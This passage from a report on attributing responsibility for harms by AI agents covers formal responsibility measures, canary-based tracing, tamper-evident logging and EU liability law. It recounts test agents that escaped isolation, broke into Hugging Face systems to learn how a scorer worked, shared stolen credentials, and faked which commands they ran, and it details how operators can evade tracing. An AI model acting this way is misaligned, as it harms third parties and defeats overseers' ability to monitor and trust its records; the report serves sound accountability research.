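| Strategic responsibility (Baier and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inexcusable responsibility | Yes | No | Yes |

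Surprisingly, both demanding standards hold the agent responsible in the last column, even though it had nobody to ask. This is because the agent could always have left the folder alone, which was certain to avoid *h*. If the agent is judged only on late payments, every deletion that goes wrong is inexcusable. By the same reasoning, every driver in an accident is at fault because they could have stayed at home. Such a standard of conduct amounts to the total ban on deletions again. Ignorance becomes an excuse only when the outcome also includes what the agent was supposed to achieve.

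### Whether it pays not to look

One objection to excusing ignorance is that it rewards agents for staying ignorant. An agent that never opens a configuration file will not learn about the payment job in it, and will score better on some of these measures than an agent that opened the file.

Blame based on an agent's actual beliefs is open to this objection, though not in the most obvious way. Before the agent opens any log, each old folder has a 5% chance of being in use, so the blame for deleting one is 0.05. If the agent reads the log and finds no access, the blame falls to 0.012. If the log shows access, the chance that somebody uses the folder rises to about 30%, and the blame rises to about 0.30. For an agent that would delete the folder whatever the log showed, the average blame is 0.05 whether it looks or not.

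A limit on blame puts an agent that looks for harm at a disadvantage. Suppose the company forbids any deletion with a blame above 0.1 and otherwise wants as much free space as possible. An agent that never reads the logs is allowed to delete all 200 old folders, because each has a blame of 0.05, and about ten of them will be in use. An agent that reads the logs has to spare the 27 or so that show access. It frees less space but deletes only about two folders that somebody needs. A company that compared the agents by space freed and rules obeyed would prefer the first, which causes about five times as much harm.

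Strategic responsibility mostly avoids the objection because it counts looking as one of the agent's possible actions. An agent that could have asked is responsible whether or not it did. It is also responsible if it first makes itself unable to ask, for instance by deleting the partner's contact details. Baier and colleagues look for a safe strategy at any point in the run, and the agent had one before the deletion.

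But this answer works only for conclusive checks. Reading the access log is not a safe strategy, because 20% of the folders in use have logs that show no activity. If the outcome is *wrong* and the agent has nobody to ask, an agent that ignored the log is no more strategically responsible than one that read it carefully. That seems a mistake, since reading the log would have avoided four in five of the harmful deletions.

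Baier and colleagues also assume that the players know the game, including who the other players are, but the maintenance agent may never have heard of the partner. Whoever draws up the game then decides whether "ask the partner" was among the agent's options. They might replace it with "ask everybody who has permission to read the folder", which requires no knowledge of the payment job.

### When somebody removed the check

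Suppose an engineer at the company had switched off the agent's ability to send messages, perhaps for a good reason, such as stopping it from leaking data. The agent then deletes the folder without asking, and the outcome is *wrong*.

By the time the agent acts, it has no safe strategy. At the start of the game, the engineer and the agent had one together, in which the engineer leaves messaging on and the agent asks. The engineer had no safe strategy alone, because the agent might have deleted the folder without asking even with messaging on. So the pair is strategically responsible, and each has a 1/2 share. Assigning the agent half is hard to justify, since every option it had left risked harm.

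Causal responsibility gives a more useful answer about the engineer because it takes the agent's strategy as given. The engineer's decision made a difference only if the agent would have asked when it could, rather than deleting the folder regardless. Nobody could be sure which a human employee would have done, but the company can test a software agent by switching messaging back on in a copy of the original situation and running the agent fifty times.

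If the engineer leaves the agent no choice, say by adding a program that deletes old folders in the agent's name, the agent is not strategically responsible for anything. Yazdanpanah and colleagues conclude the same about a man who shoots somebody under the influence of medication, because he has no strategy that would avoid the death he causes.

Philosophers and computer scientists use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where the design of a joint decision leaves no single party accountable. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that, when everybody can see everything, a procedure avoids this gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", which roughly means that it always leads to a point where one party can settle the outcome. The company could try to arrange this by giving every shared folder an owner who has the final say on deleting it. As with the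 approval rule, the owner would also need a way to find out who reads the folder.

### Responsibility for taking a risk

When checks are imperfect, an account of responsibility needs probabilities. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) measures how much each party's strategy adds to the chance of a bad outcome. In one example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and they crash if neither brakes. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with a probability of 0.2 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2.

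Suppose neither braked. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the chance of a crash if that group had kept to its strategy and the others had done their best to avoid one:

| Cars that keep to "don't brake" | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Car 1 only | 0.6 |
| Car 2 only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

Car 1's refusal to brake raises the chance of a crash by 0.8 if car 2 doesn't brake either (1 − 0.2) and by 0.48 if it does (0.6 − 0.12). Its degree of responsibility is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives car 2 a degree of 0.24. Car 1's degree is higher because its brakes work better, so it gave up a better chance of preventing the crash. The two degrees add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk that neither car could have removed.

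For late payments, the maintenance agent's degree is 0.012, because deleting the folder raises the chance of harm from zero to 1.2%. This equals its blame, but the probability now comes from the model of the situation, so the agent can't lower its degree by believing something convenient. The degree is the same for a deletion that happens to do no harm, because it measures only the risk the agent took.

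Mu and Najib let strategies depend on the full state of the world, so their best alternative may use information that the agent lacks. When the agent is judged on *wrong* and has nobody to ask, their method compares it with one that deletes exactly the folders nobody needs. It gives the agent a degree of 0.012 for not matching a strategy that it couldn't have followed. The degree ought to be 0, because deleting the folder had the lowest chance of being wrong among the strategies the agent could follow. Handling this case requires a logic that includes the agent's knowledge. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that combines knowledge with probability, time and strategic power.

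Mu and Najib also let agents weigh their responsibility against their rewards, so a car can weigh a shorter journey against its share of responsibility for a possible crash. This is closer to the company's problem than *wrong* is, because under *wrong*, 40 GB of wasted space is as bad as a thousand late payments.

### What it costs to check

The time a computer needs to answer these questions grows with the size of the problem, and the accounts differ greatly in how fast.

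| Account | Question | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Baier and colleagues | Is this group responsible? | Polynomial in the size of the game tree |
| Yazdanpanah and colleagues | Is this group responsible, given what happened? | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Mu and Najib | Does a formula about degrees of responsibility hold? | Within PSPACE |
| De Giacomo and colleagues | Does this strategy risk inexcusable responsibility? | 2EXPTIME-complete, but polynomial in the size of the strategy |

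Δ₂ᴾ covers problems that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it had a solver for NP problems, such as scheduling puzzles. PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory, but the best known methods for the hardest ones take exponential time. A 2EXPTIME-complete problem can take doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2^(2ⁿ).

The rows measure size differently, so Baier and colleagues' result is not directly comparable with the rest, though it looks far better. A game tree lists every possible course of events separately, so thirty yes-or-no choices in a row give more than a billion endings. The other accounts start from more compact descriptions, and much of their computation goes into expanding them. Dividing responsibility between individuals is harder still, because the Shapley value takes every possible group into account.

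*STV* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik, 2019) presents an experimental software tool for such questions. The tool looks for strategies under imperfect information, a problem the paper describes as hard both in theory and in practice. The examples behind the definitions (a poisoned king, two cars at a junction, and a robot with one plant) are much smaller than any real deployment, and all are invented rather than recorded from runs of a language-model agent.

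For a real agent, writing the game down may be the harder part. Somebody has to list the players, their options at each point, which situations each player could tell apart, and the outcome of every combination of choices. The maintenance agent's trace records one path through that game and, at best, gives a good account of what the agent itself knew.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues assume a judge who knows the whole game and everything that happened in it. They suggest two kinds of less informed judge for future work. A *cautious* judge would hold a group responsible only if it is responsible in every history that fits the evidence, while a *credulous* judge would do so if it is responsible in at least one such history. De Giacomo and colleagues' test for a recorded history is credulous in this sense, because it is met if the agent would be responsible under at least one behaviour of its environment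 that fits the record.

A credulous judge who saw only the agent's trace would hold the agent responsible for late payments even in run B, where nobody needed the folder and no payment was late. A cautious judge with the same evidence would clear the agent even in run A, where its deletion caused the failure. The partner's log rules out run B, but the two judges would still disagree until they saw a listing of the folder's contents, which distinguishes run A from run D.

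## Tracing a harm in one organisation's records to an agent run in another's

Comparing the partner's log with the company's records would settle what neither judge can settle from the trace alone, but someone first has to realise that both concern the same event. In July 2026, two well-equipped companies took a week after an attack ended to make that connection.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

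OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. A technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
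| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym test |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |

(Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the customer enquiry to 16 July.)

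By 16 July, Hugging Face's staff had used language models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct a timeline and list the credentials involved, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They still didn't know which model was driving the agents, or even whether it was a hosted model or one that the attacker ran privately.

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a fuller timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Few victims get as much of an attacker's record as Hugging Face did. It had retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine they were using as a base, and matched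 these with the logs of its own platform.

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. The transcripts showed the intrusion, because the agents sent the commands and read the results during their runs, but nobody at OpenAI had recognised it. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is assessing its own new system with hindsight, but its estimate implies that the warning signs were already in the transcripts. The transcripts lacked only what happened afterwards, such as Hugging Face's work to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

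The alert of 19 July concerned agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. While investigating these attacks, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of its own incident. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

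The shared credentials alone would have been weak evidence, since two unrelated intruders can steal the same password. The account and the server name made a coincidence much less likely. But the companies might have taken far longer to compare their evidence if the agents had stopped on 13 July and caused no trouble at OpenAI.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, show that multiple runs contributed to the harm. They spent six days at OpenAI for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent might use a credential that another had found and posted. Tracing an action to the run that carried it out would therefore identify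 only some of the runs involved.

The investigators also disagreed about the agents' goal. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that the goal was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that it was mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either goal fits an attempt to cheat on the test, and the disagreement doesn't affect whose agents they were.

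### A published package and a government portal

Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July, which followed the search of its stored test runs, included a case in which its model published a software package that then ran on 15 systems outside the company. The transcript of the run contained the upload, which had gone unread. The package's effects were on other people's machines, and a transcript shows such effects only if the package reports back while the session is open. This case is therefore more like the deleted folder than the Hugging Face intrusion is, although publishing a harmful package looks suspicious, unlike deleting an old folder.

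In the other case, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Since the company knew before it told the government, its own records presumably contained the access, but nobody recognised it for at least six weeks. Tracing did not cause the last part of the delay, which was at least ten days, because OpenAI already knew whose portal it was.

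### What each side can search for

Tracing is usually difficult because each side has only part of the evidence and can't look up the rest. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for agents that use a model hosted by a vendor. The victim sees the agent's actions, the accounts it used and its network traffic, none of which necessarily identifies the vendor, the session or the customer. The vendor logs the input, output, time, session and customer account for every call to the model, but doesn't see what the agent's software does with the output.

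A complaint such as "an agent attacked our server on Saturday" gives the vendor almost nothing to search for among millions of sessions. Without a complaint, the vendor may have no reason to search. In the Hugging Face case, the logged identities were also misleading, because the agents had used other people's credentials.

Human attackers also hide behind stolen accounts, and investigators catch some of them by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders. Chocron and colleagues accept that this works for individual incidents, but they are concerned about the time each investigation takes when one operator can run many agents at once.

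OpenAI both supplied the model and ran the agents, which made tracing simpler. The folder case may involve three organisations: the company that runs the maintenance agent, the vendor that hosts its model and the partner that suffers the harm.

### Planting something for the vendor to find

Chocron and colleagues propose to give the vendor something to search for. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a recognisable signal into content that the agent will read. The signal, which they call a canary, passes into the model's input and so into the vendor's log. The protocol has four steps:

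1. **Inject.** The authority draws up a list of *n* possible signals, secretly picks *k* of them at random and works them into a message, web page or file that the agent is likely to read.
2. **Request.** It records the time τ at which the agent read the content and sends the vendor the *k* signals and a window from τ − δ to τ + δ. The margin δ allows for delays and inaccurate clocks.
3. **Search.** The vendor checks every session active in that window and keeps those that contain at least *m* of the *k* signals.
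4. **Return.** The vendor gets a ranked list of matching sessions. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or pass the result to the authority.

If the agent's operator isn't trying to hide, one random code is enough (*k* = *m* = 1). The authority might reply to a troublesome sales agent with "your reference is RMA-7T4Q19", and the vendor would then search for that text.

An operator who wants to hide can have a program rewrite everything before it reaches the model, which would destroy the code. For such cases, the authority uses *semantic* canaries, which are signals carried by meaning or style. In a phone call, these might be an angry tone, a certain topic and a habit of answering questions with questions. Few sessions in the same few minutes will share all these features, even though many callers are angry. The vendor needs a trained classifier to recognise the canaries.

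Even if the operator knows the full list of *n* signals, it doesn't know which *k* the authority picked. Suppose *n* = 30, *k* = 5 and *m* = 3. The operator escapes if it suppresses at least three of the five. If it always suppresses the same 15 signals, it has a 50% chance of escaping, and it would have to suppress 28 to be certain. Chocron and colleagues choose signals that the agent needs for its work, so that suppressing them makes the agent less effective. For example, a scam agent that can't tell whether its victim is angry will be worse at manipulating them.

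### How often the search finds the right session

When the operator filtered nothing, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation or a web server's response. Ordinary web tools sometimes removed codes, depending on where they were placed. They also tested filters on an agent solving hacking challenges. Codes in filenames still reached the model 90% of the time with a filter that removed tracking data, and 77% of the time with one that targeted canaries.

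The table gives their results for semantic canaries, with five signals in each case. In the "targeted" column, the operator knew the full list and rewrote every listed feature it found.

| Setting | Signals needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
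| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The error rates in the last column are the most troubling for practical use. If 10,000 sessions are active during the window, an error rate of 1.5% produces about 150 false matches alongside the one real one. At 10.6% there would be over a thousand. A stricter search of conversations, which required six of nine signals for a match, reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches in 10,000 sessions, but it found only 79% of the marked conversations. An abuse team may be able to review a list of that size, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone.

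Targeted rewriting worked well in conversations, where each signal appears in only a few places. But in a separate test with nine signals, it doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. An operator could instead drop every session that seems to contain enough of the listed signals, but to avoid the stricter search of conversations, it would also have to throw away 84% of the unmarked conversations.

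The experiments probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for hacking challenges comes from only 150 sessions. For web pages and hacking challenges, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material to analyse.

### A signal after the session has closed

The protocol works only if a vendor hosts the model, keeps its logs and agrees to search them. It also requires the agent to read the planted content, which is a serious problem for tracing delayed harms. By the time the payment job fails, the maintenance agent's session has closed, so the agent cannot read anything planted after the failure.

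But the definition of a simple canary also covers any long piece of the agent's input that is unique within the search window. Suppose the missing file is called "settlement_QX71_final.csv" and the agent listed the folder's contents before deleting it. The vendor could search its old logs for that name. The partner knows only that the file was there at the last successful run, so the window would be about a month instead of a few minutes. If the agent deleted the folder without listing its contents, the vendor would have to search for the folder's name, which might be a common one like "exports".

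A match would show only that a session had *read* the name. A backup agent that listed the same folder would match too. To find out which session deleted the file, investigators must check the agent's actions as well as its inputs.

Hugging Face might have done something similar on 13 July by sending several vendors distinctive text that its servers had returned to the agents. To find it, OpenAI would have had to search its internal test runs, because the text would not have appeared in customer accounts.

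Privacy is another difficulty. The vendor runs the search and doesn't show the authority any unrelated sessions, and Chocron and colleagues want all requests to be authenticated, limited in number and open to audit. Even so, an authority could plant a code on a political group's website and ask which customers' agents had read it. The protocol can't distinguish such a request from a legitimate one, so preventing misuse depends largely on who may make requests and who checks them.

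### Reconstructing a run from what it left behind

If nobody has planted a signal, investigators have to use the files and logs that remain. Hugging Face's staff used such records to group the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters and decipher most of the agents' encrypted commands. But they depended on agent logs that happened to be retrievable from somebody else's machine, and they recovered only some of those.

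Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

An investigator can miss relevant activity even with the vendor's help. Wijk and colleagues returned to OpenAI twice, partly because their first sets of transcripts were incomplete, and even then a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

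They also found that some agents had learned to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. About 7% of the transcripts were false in places, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different logs. Either way, an investigator can't assume that an agent's transcript accurately lists what the agent did.

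### Deciding in advance what to record

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) starts from that problem, which it describes as a record produced by the suspects. HANSARD is a proposed architecture for systems with several agents. It puts recording programs, called witnesses, at five points: model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and task delegation. The witnesses run outside the agents, which can't give them instructions.

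Before the system starts work, its operator seals and publishes a *readiness profile*. This lists the channels the witnesses cover, the known channels they don't cover, and how long the operator will keep the records. An investigator can then distinguish evidence that has gone missing from evidence nobody planned to collect. In the folder case, the profile might list every file operation on the company's storage as covered and the partner's systems as not covered.

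The witnesses protect the record by chaining entries together. Each entry eᵢ gets a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If someone later changes an entry, its hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. The system regularly publishes the latest hash in a log that nobody can rewrite, so the operator can't recalculate the whole chain without being noticed.

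### Why an untampered log can be incomplete

A valid chain shows that nobody has altered its entries, but not that it is complete, because a dishonest recorder could drop an entry instead of adding it. Sardianos and colleagues therefore have each witness number its entries. If entry 43 arrives right after 41, the system can immediately raise an alarm that 42 is missing.

That leaves at least two gaps. An action gets no number if it takes a route without a witness, for example if the maintenance agent writes a script that another program runs later. Also, if the missing entry is the last one in a session, there is no later number to show that it is missing. The company could close the second gap by having the witness end each session with a signed count of its entries.

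The numbering also covers only the company's own channels, so even a log without gaps would not contain the late payments.

No safeguard within one organisation can fully protect against somebody who controls the recording. Sardianos and colleagues argue that the most one can do is compare records across organisations, since a false entry in one may conflict with a true entry in another. HANSARD requires this kind of corroboration before an investigator names a responsible party. In the folder case, the partner's log would provide it, because the company can't edit that log.

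### Replaying a run that may come out differently

Investigators may want to rerun an agent to see what made it act, for example by testing whether it would still have deleted the folder if the manager had not written "clear out the old stuff". But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same input can lead to a different action.

HANSARD would save a *determinism capsule* containing the model's version, random seed and sampling settings, and every tool response. A replay uses the saved responses, so it doesn't delete anything again. If the run still can't be reproduced exactly, the investigator repeats it many times and reports a range. Suppose the agent still tries to delete the folder in 40 of 50 replays without the manager's message. The deletion rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%, so the message probably wasn't decisive.

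Replays can also show what one agent contributed to a harm. Let v(S) be the drop in the probability of harm when the investigator removes a set of agents S from the replay. If a second cleanup agent would have deleted the folder a day later, removing either agent alone changes nothing, so v is 0 for each. Removing both prevents the harm, so v is 1 for the pair. Sardianos and colleagues measure this with

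ρ = (v(all) − Σ v(each agent)) / v(all).

Here ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, which means that no agent made a difference alone. If instead one agent had to find the folder and another had to delete it, removing either would prevent the harm, and ρ would be (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A high value warns investigators that somebody may have spread a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that no single one seems to matter. It would probably be high for the Hugging Face intrusion too, where several agents reproduced one another's techniques. (To find individual causes in such cases, HANSARD uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.)

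Even with the capsule, a replay requires access to the original model, which the vendor may have withdrawn or restricted. OpenAI, for example, locked away the research model that led the intrusion. The saved tool responses also end where the original session did, so a replay can help explain the deletion but not the late payments.

### Attaching the run's identity to what it changes

Reconstruction would be easier if every change carried a label that said where it came from. PROV-DM, a web standard for provenance, provides a vocabulary for this, and HANSARD's records follow it. Three of its relations would describe the deletion:

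- the file *wasInvalidatedBy* the deletion
- the deletion *wasAssociatedWith* the maintenance agent
- the maintenance agent *actedOnBehalfOf* the company

With such a label, the storage system could leave a marker where the folder had been. The payment job would still fail on day 20, but its error message could read "deleted on day 1 by run M-0417" instead of "file not found". The partner would know within minutes which run to ask the company about, and nobody would have to search millions of sessions.

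The label is useful only if the agent can't choose it. An agent that breaks into a system with someone else's credentials won't label itself accurately, so the storage system or a witness has to attach the label. Both organisations also have to keep the label when data passes between them. If the partner's software replaces every error message with "job failed", the run number is lost.

Provenance labels can reveal details that an outside partner doesn't need to know, such as which employee started the agent or what the task was. A random run number keeps these details private, because only the company that ran the agent can look up what the number refers to.

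### The records that connect the failed payments to the deletion

The partner already has one advantage over Hugging Face, because it knows whose shared folder its job was reading. It can go straight to the company, which then has to find the right run. The two firms would need to answer these questions:

| Question | Record | Held by | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the payments fail? | Job log for day 20, with the path of the missing file | Partner | The failure could have another cause |
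| Did the job need that file? | Job configuration and the log of its last successful run | Partner | The job might have had a fallback |
| Which folder at the company does the path refer to? | Settings of the shared drive | Both | The two firms may use different names for the same folder |
| Was the file there on day 1? | Folder listing from just before the deletion | Company | Somebody at the partner may have removed it earlier, as in run D |
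| Which run deleted the folder? | Storage log with a run number | Company | It could be any agent or employee with access |
| Did anybody restore or replace the file later? | Storage log for days 1 to 20 | Company | A second deletion might be to blame |
| What did the agent know and do? | The trace with the same run number | Company | The link to the run remains, but not the reason for the deletion |

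The run number matters because a company may let all its agents use the same storage account. The storage log would then show only that "maintenance-service" had deleted the folder. The time of the deletion would identify the agent if it was the only one active at that minute, but not if fifty were running at once.

The vendor's log isn't in the table because the company should have its own trace. If the company has lost that trace, or the partner suspects that somebody has edited it, the vendor's copy of the model's inputs and outputs could replace part of it. That copy would contain the deletion command that the model wrote and, if the agent's software passed the receipt back to the model, the receipt as well.

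All these records have to be kept until somebody asks for them. If the company erases storage logs after 14 days, the record of the deletion disappears before the payment job fails. The logs need to last at least as long as the holding period for a deleted folder, which conflicts with the usual privacy advice to delete logs early. HANSARD's partial solution is to keep the hashes longer than the contents. A hash can later confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but nobody can recover a lost folder listing from it.

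Neither firm has to hand over its whole log. The partner can send the file's path, the error message and the times of the last two job runs, without any payment details. The company can reply with the matching storage entries and the relevant lines of the listing. This exchange can happen only if the partner reports the failure and the company is willing to check its records.

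## How liability law treats a causal link that is hard to prove

If the company refuses to check its records, the partner can take it to court. The partner would then have to prove that the agent's deletion made its payments late, but the storage log and the folder listing that could prove it belong to the company.

### The burden of proof

In civil cases the claimant normally has the burden of proof, so the claimant loses if the evidence leaves the judge unsure about causation. Countries differ on how sure the judge has to be. An English court asks whether the causal link is more likely than not, while a German court normally has to be convinced of it.

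Suppose the partner can produce only its own log. The log fits run A, where the agent deleted the file, but it also fits runs C and D, where the partner's own staff had removed it. An English judge would treat causation as fully proved if they put run A at 60%, but as not proved if they put it at 45%. A German judge would probably dismiss the claim in both cases.

### Consequences too remote to pay for

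Proving the cause may not be enough, because courts make people pay for only some of the consequences of their acts. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, oil had leaked from a ship into Sydney harbour, caught fire and damaged a wharf. The ship's operator did not have to pay for the fire damage, because nobody in its position could reasonably have foreseen that oil on water would burn. Under this test, the *kind* of damage has to be foreseeable, but the exact course of events does not.

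The outcome then depends largely on how the judge describes the damage. Anyone can foresee that deleting a shared folder may destroy a file somebody needs, but a thousand late payments at another firm nineteen days later sound much harder to foresee. Since the test is what a reasonable company would have foreseen, an agent's failure to look doesn't help its owner.

Contract law has a similar limit. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the lost profits because the carrier had not known that the mill would stop without the part. A partner that never told the company about its payment job would have the same problem recovering its losses. If the partner had told the company, someone could also have told the agent.

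The partner's loss is also purely financial, and English negligence law rarely compensates such losses. When contractors cut a factory's power cable in *Spartan Steel* (1972), the factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit on that metal, but not the profit on batches it couldn't start. The partner's best claim is therefore probably under its contract with the company.

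### Software as a product

Product liability removes one obstacle for claimants, who don't have to show that anybody was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and expressly includes software among products. Its preamble, in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), adds that this covers AI systems and software that customers use over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

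A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If a product is meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, they also consider whether it failed to do so. Courts could apply the same test to a guard that a company sells for AI agents.

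Under the directive, the company in the invented case counts as the agent's manufacturer if it developed the agent for its own use, or if it substantially modified a purchased agent outside the maker's control and put it into service. It isn't liable merely for using an agent that somebody else made. In that case the claim is against the agent's maker, and possibly against the vendor of a defective model inside it.

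### Why the late payments don't count

The partner can't claim compensation under the directive, because only natural persons have that right. Its missing file wouldn't qualify either, because the directive covers the loss of data only if the data isn't used for professional purposes. The preamble excludes data with any professional use, even if the owner also uses it privately. The directive also covers death, injury, and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for professional purposes.

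If the thousand late payments were wages, the people waiting for them would be natural persons, but they would have no claim under the directive for the delay itself. According to the preamble, pure economic loss alone does not trigger liability. The directive does not affect claims under contract or other national rules.

The example would fall within the directive if one of the partner's employees had stored her family photos in the folder. Because she is a natural person and the photos are private data, she could claim the $2,000 that a specialist charges to recover them. She would have no such loss if the company had kept the folder recoverable for 45 days and restored the photos free of charge. The same point about backups appears in the preamble.

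The manager's careless message, "clear out the old stuff", would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person, because the acts of third parties don't lower that liability. Her own fault might reduce it, for instance if a court thought she should have kept a copy.

### Getting hold of the evidence

The employee must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The order can require the maker to compile new documents from its data, and judges can ask for the evidence in a form that people can understand. The maker can also request evidence from the employee.

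However, the maker may have only its model's logs, while the company has the storage log and the folder listing. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Germany has gone further by letting courts order suppliers, software providers and authorities outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence if the claimant files a motion, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). These third parties can still withhold trade secrets. An unjustified refusal can lead to penalties, but it doesn't count against the maker.

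### When a court must presume a defect or a cause

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the directive requires courts to presume some of this in certain situations, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
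| A defect | An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage |
| A causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she can't prove is likely |

If a maker withholds its logs, the court therefore presumes that the agent was defective, but does not automatically presume that the defect caused the loss. For that, the employee would also need to show that the loss is typical of the defect. If the defect is that the agent deletes folders without checking who uses them, lost files are the typical result, and the court should presume that the defect caused the loss. That presumption would be wrong in run D, and the maker could rebut it with the folder listing, if it could get one.

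The rule on excessive difficulty seems designed for AI, since the preamble names machine learning as an example of complex technology and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works. But the employee's difficulty has little to do with machine learning. She can't prove her case because nobody listed the files before the agent deleted them, and she would have the same problem if a person had deleted them. The directive refers to difficulties "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity". The words "in particular" allow for other kinds of difficulty, but courts will have to decide which ones qualify.

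Such presumptions have some precedent. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case described in Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

The time limits also allow for harms that surface late. A claimant has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, so a slow search for the responsible agent doesn't normally use up that time. She must also sue within ten years of the product reaching the market, or within 25 years if a personal injury appeared too late for her to meet the ten-year limit. A substantial modification, including one made by a software update, starts a new period for the modified product.

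### Which products and which countries

The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. An agent already on sale by 8 December stays under the 1985 rules unless an update or its own continuous learning later modifies it substantially.

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many started late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany published its act on 27 October. In November, a committee of Sweden's parliament backed a law that would not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*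 (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

These delays matter to claimants because a person generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company. The national versions may also differ, although states are supposed to adopt rules neither stricter nor weaker than the directive's. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for courts there to presume causation.

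### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

Logs required by the EU's AI Act of 2024 could supply some of the missing evidence. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Logs kept for only six months would still exist when a monthly payment job next runs, but they could be deleted before a yearly audit.

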